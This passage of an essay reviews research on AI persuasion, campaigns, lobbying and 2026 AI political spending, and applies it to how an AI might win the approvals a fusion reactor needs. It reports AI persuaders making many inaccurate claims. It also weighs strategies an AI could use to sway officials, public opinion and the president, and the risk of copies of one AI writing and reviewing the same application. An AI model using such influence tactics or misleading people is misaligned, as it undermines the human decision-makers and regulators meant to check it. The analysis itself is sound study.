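*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people recruited online. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

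The researchers tried hard to give the human persuaders a chance. They held a four-round tournament among 1,154 ordinary people and invited roughly the top tenth to compete. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The researchers also recruited 19 professional canvassers from Britain, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations.

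| Persuader | Average shift towards the proposal, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 12.9 |

The researchers' main estimate is that none of the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments was as persuasive as the AI was on average. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

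Eight hours of coaching improved the debaters' performance too little to distinguish from chance, even though they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and look up what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

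That result matters for a reactor because some of the persuading happens aloud, at public meetings like the ones Helion held, where a speaker can't deliver 294 words in a second. An AI might have a large advantage in answering every resident's letter but none at the hearing where the board votes. The experiments covered only text, so they don't show how persuasive an AI would be in speech.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. This is some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The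 evidence is not strong, because few people are harmed by giving an extra 21 pence to charity.

Most of the persuasive effect wore off. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to detect. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months.

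A county board usually votes months after it first hears of a project, and by then one persuasive conversation would have lost about 85% of its effect. An AI could talk to the board members again the night before the vote. Nobody has yet tested whether repeating the conversation adds to its effect or whether people get tired of it.

### Why more facts persuade, even wrong ones

An earlier and larger study helps explain where the AI's advantage comes from. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 British adults. They varied how the models were trained and instructed, and measured how much each change added to the shift in people's opinions:

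| Change | Added shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
| Writing at least 12 replies and sending the most promising one (open models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the listener | 0.4 |

Personal information had only a small effect, and the models did better by giving everyone a lot of facts. This is surprising because many people fear that an AI will tailor its arguments to each listener. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. The 2026 experiments fit this pattern, with the AI making about 37 such claims per conversation when it wrote freely and about 12 when the researchers slowed it down.

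Many of these claims were wrong. When the researchers told the newer version of GPT-4o to use facts, 38% of its claims were inaccurate, compared with 22% under other instructions. They estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16% in the study.

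The false claims seem to have been a by-product. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. An aligned AI with a sound reactor and plenty of true things to say about it should therefore lose little persuasiveness by being honest.

Making many claims is most persuasive to people who can't check them. In the 2026 experiments, participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false. A safety regulator employs people to check claims, so an AI that wrote to a licensing office the way it writes to survey participants might lengthen the review by giving the staff more to check. A county board falls between survey participants and a regulator, since its members are not engineers but can ask engineers for advice.

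### Why election campaigns persuade so few people

Real campaigns have much less success than these experiments might suggest. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 field experiments on how mail, phone calls, advertisements and visits affect Americans' choice of candidate. Their best guess is that contact in the last two months before a general election wins over about one voter in 800. The most optimistic figure they consider defensible is one in 175. They also ran nine studies of their own with a door-to-door canvassing organisation and found an average effect of zero.

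Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that voters in a general election already have a party label to go by, have heard both sides for weeks, and have kept whatever information they cared about. Some campaigns did change minds when they reached voters months earlier and researchers measured the effect immediately, but it faded before the election. Conditions in Hackenburg's study favored persuasion much more. Participants were paid to discuss a policy not tied to a candidate, heard only one side, and gave their answer immediately. They also answered with a number on a scale, and someone who moved from 20 to 33 would still vote no.

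Campaigns did have an effect where voters had no party label to guide them. In votes on ballot measures, contacting voters increased support by about 3 percentage points on average. The estimate for primaries, where members of one party choose their candidate, was somewhat higher but very uncertain. Approving a power plant is usually more like a ballot measure than a presidential election, so a campaign for a reactor would probably have some effect. But three points is small, and would not have reversed the referendum in Maine, where 59% voted to ban the power line.

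### What lobbying changes in Washington

Persuading officials can achieve less than persuading voters, because officials can't always act on what they believe. A reviewer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission who liked and believed the AI would still need evidence that the plant was safe, colleagues who agreed, and reasons that would hold up if an opponent went to court. Changing the law would remove some of these constraints, but the AI would then have to compete with lobbyists for other interests.

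Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, measured how often attempts to change policy succeed. Between 1999 and 2002 they interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials about 98 randomly chosen lobbying issues, and they followed each issue for four years. Policy did not change on 58 of the issues, changed modestly on 13 and changed significantly on 27. Lobbyists rarely work on hopeless causes, so the success rate for everything that people want from Congress must be lower. But significant changes were about twice as common as modest ones, so asking for entirely new reactor rules may be no less realistic than asking for a small amendment.

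The most common early obstacle was that nobody in power was paying attention. Baumgartner and colleagues found that policymakers seldom lacked information and were more often overwhelmed by it, which is a problem for an AI whose main advantage is supplying more facts faster. Most issues also had hundreds of specialists who already knew the background. If a lobbyist's new argument left something out, one of them would soon point it out to everyone else, whereas a survey participant alone with a chatbot has nobody to do this.

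Money made less difference than one might expect. A side seeking change that moved from the bottom fifth to the top fifth in resources, relative to its opponents, would raise its chance of getting some change within two years from 17% to 32%. For defenders of existing policy, the same move would raise the chance of success from 76% to 94%. Only 19 of the 98 issues had a large imbalance of resources, because when a rich group pushes for change, other rich groups tend to resist. An AI that every side could hire would probably leave this balance roughly unchanged. A superintelligence that only one side had might upset it, but the study can't show by how much because all the lobbyists in it were human.

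The president's position mattered more than money. Existing policy had an 88% chance of surviving two years when the administration was not pushing for change, and a 29% chance when it was. Presidents probably push for changes they expect to get, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, if an AI could have only one long conversation in Washington, the president would be the best person to talk to.

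### Seven approvals for one plant

A persuader who usually wins can still fail if enough different bodies have to agree. If *n* veto players decide independently and each agrees with probability *p*, the chance that all of them agree is

*p*^*n*.

A fusion plant depends on decisions by about seven groups: the prototype's funders, the agency that licenses its radioactive material, the agency that licenses the commercial plant, the local board, the investors, the grid operator and the buyers.

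| Chance that each body agrees | Chance that all seven agree |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.48 |
| 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 0.99 | 0.93 |

If a power plant needs seven independent approvals and its developer has an 80% chance of winning each, the developer has only about a 21% chance of winning them all. An AI that raised each chance to 95% would more than triple the overall chance, so a modest gain in persuasiveness matters a lot when it applies to every approval. The project would still fail about 30% of the time, and the improvement would be much smaller if the AI were brilliant with local politicians but no better than anyone else with investors.

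One way the calculation is too pessimistic is that it treats the decisions as independent, when the public mood can affect all of them. Suppose that the mood is equally likely to be good or bad, and that each body agrees with probability 0.95 when the mood is good and 0.65 when it is bad. The average is still 0.8, but the chance that all seven agree rises from 0.21 to 0.37, because approvals tend to come together. When the mood is bad, the chance is only 0.05, so an AI might do better to work on public opinion than on any single official.

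A refusal is also rarely final. If a developer could reapply once to any body that refused, with the same chance of success, each body would eventually agree with probability 0.96, and all seven would agree with probability 0.75. In practice, a board that has refused once is more likely to refuse again, and every appeal takes time. Many refusals would therefore delay the plant rather than stop it.

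A legislature can also remove several vetoes at once, as Germany's parliament partly did for its gas terminals. Suppose one law could replace five of the seven approvals, each of which has an 80% chance of being granted. The chance of getting all five separately is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so asking for the law is better only if it has more than a 33% chance of passing. In the American figures from Baumgartner and colleagues, a side seeking change had about a 24% chance of success within two years when the administration did not oppose it. By that measure, the AI should apply to the five bodies separately unless it has the president's support.

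### Einstein and the cat

All this evidence comes from humans and from AI systems well short of superintelligence, and people disagree about how much more persuasive a far more intelligent system could be. Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer and essayist, argued in a 2016 talk that intelligence does not give anyone the power to make others comply. In his example, if Einstein wanted his cat to get into a carrier and the cat refused, his genius would not help him. He would have to use force, which might well fail too.

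The measurements support Cegłowski up to a point. A chess champion beats an ordinary player practically every time, but the elite debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points, compared with 4.7 for random members of the public. Talent seems to matter less in persuasion than in chess. More computing power doesn't help much either, since a model with a hundred times as much would gain only about 3.2 points by the 2025 estimate. Hackenburg and colleagues also mention theories of communication in which there are hard psychological limits to how far anyone can be persuaded.

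*Artificial Influence* (2023), an analysis of persuasion by AI, gives several reasons to expect more. An AI can draft many replies and send the best one, never gets tired or impatient, can play whatever role suits the listener, and has no reputation to protect. The 2025 experiments tested choosing the best of many replies, which added only about 0.6 points in commercial models. Being able to keep talking without tiring might help more, since the effects of a single conversation fade. Having no reputation to lose could be a handicap with officials, who have good reason to trust an engineer whose career would end if the reactor failed.

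A better reply to Cegłowski's example of Einstein and his cat is that an AI can choose whom to talk to. Working America, the organisation that sent out Kalla and Broockman's canvassers, ran early experiments to find out which voters it could persuade. In one state this gained it 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls and intuition, according to the Scholars Strategy Network (2017), though the method worked only in some elections. But a reactor's developers need to persuade far fewer people than a candidate does. If each of ten suitable counties had only a 20% chance of accepting the plant, and they decided independently, the chance that at least one would accept is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. An AI couldn't choose among decision-makers in this way where a single national regulator decides.

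An AI can also offer something in return. Food will often get Cegłowski's reluctant cat into its carrier, and a developer with a cheap reactor could offer a county tax revenue, jobs and lower electricity bills. The persuasion experiments did not test this, because their participants gained nothing from changing their minds. Such benefits would help least with incumbents. The owner of a gas plant that cheap fusion would ruin has a sound reason to refuse, even if other people would benefit. The developer would have to buy the owner out or win without the owner's agreement.

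Officials have also begun to consult AI, as PJM does when it reviews grid applications. An official who asks an AI whether a design is safe gives it a chance to influence the decision that no lobbyist gets, and may be less on guard than during a sales pitch. This could save a lot of time if the AI is aligned, but it would be dangerous if the AI is misaligned, particularly if copies of the same AI wrote the application and reviewed it. If the official already trusted the AI before the application arrived, it would not need to be more persuasive than a champion debater.

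Cegłowski is right that nothing guarantees a superintelligence could get a particular unwilling person to consent. But to get one plant approved, it would need to do so only if that person couldn't be replaced or compensated. Spreading the plants across a whole country would bring the problem back, because the developers would soon run out of willing counties.

### What AI companies' money bought in 2026

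An AI with valuable inventions would have money to spend on politics, and so would its developers. The AI industry already spent heavily on the American midterm elections of November 2026. Leading the Future, a network of campaign groups that wants light federal rules for AI, spent at least $54 million, and Public First, which wants stricter ones, spent more than $63 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Leading the Future's donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Anthropic gave half of the $80 million that a Public First committee raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

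Leading the Future supported 48 candidates for Congress, of whom 41 had won when NDTV Profit published its count, with two races undecided. Public First supported 17, of whom 10 won. These numbers are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future gave money to many candidates in safe seats. Its best-known success was in June, when Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost a primary for Congress. Leading the Future had spent $8 million against him and Public First had spent $15 million for him, so the side that spent more lost, as it did in Maine.

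Both networks concentrated on primaries. They spent $50.7 million there, and only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races, according to an analysis by The Intercept summarised in HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). Kalla and Broockman's results suggest this was sensible, since persuasion works better when voters can't go by party. Leading the Future itself thought money did more to make candidates known in primaries, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. The Intercept's explanation, however, is that the networks cut back once they saw how much the public disliked data centres and AI.

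Laurie Buckhout's results fit either explanation. Leading the Future took credit for helping her beat a crowded field in a Republican primary in North Carolina, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. She lost in November. Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, also lost, even though two committees linked to the industry had spent $4.8 million on her campaign and Donald Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024. Elon Musk spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, who lost nearly all the statewide races, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (2026).

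Republicans did badly everywhere that year, so the defeats of those who took AI money are only weak evidence that it hurts candidates. But they do show that even a lot of AI money could not protect those candidates. Gina Hinojosa in Texas, Sherrod Brown in Ohio and several other Democrats campaigned on voters' unease about data centres and won. In NBC's exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

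If this hostility becomes associated with one party, an AI-designed reactor could lose the advantage that ballot measures have over general elections. Voters would then judge the reactor by who supported or opposed it, and arguments about its safety or price would change fewer minds. A county board member facing re-election might reject the reactor even after the AI had convinced her it was safe.
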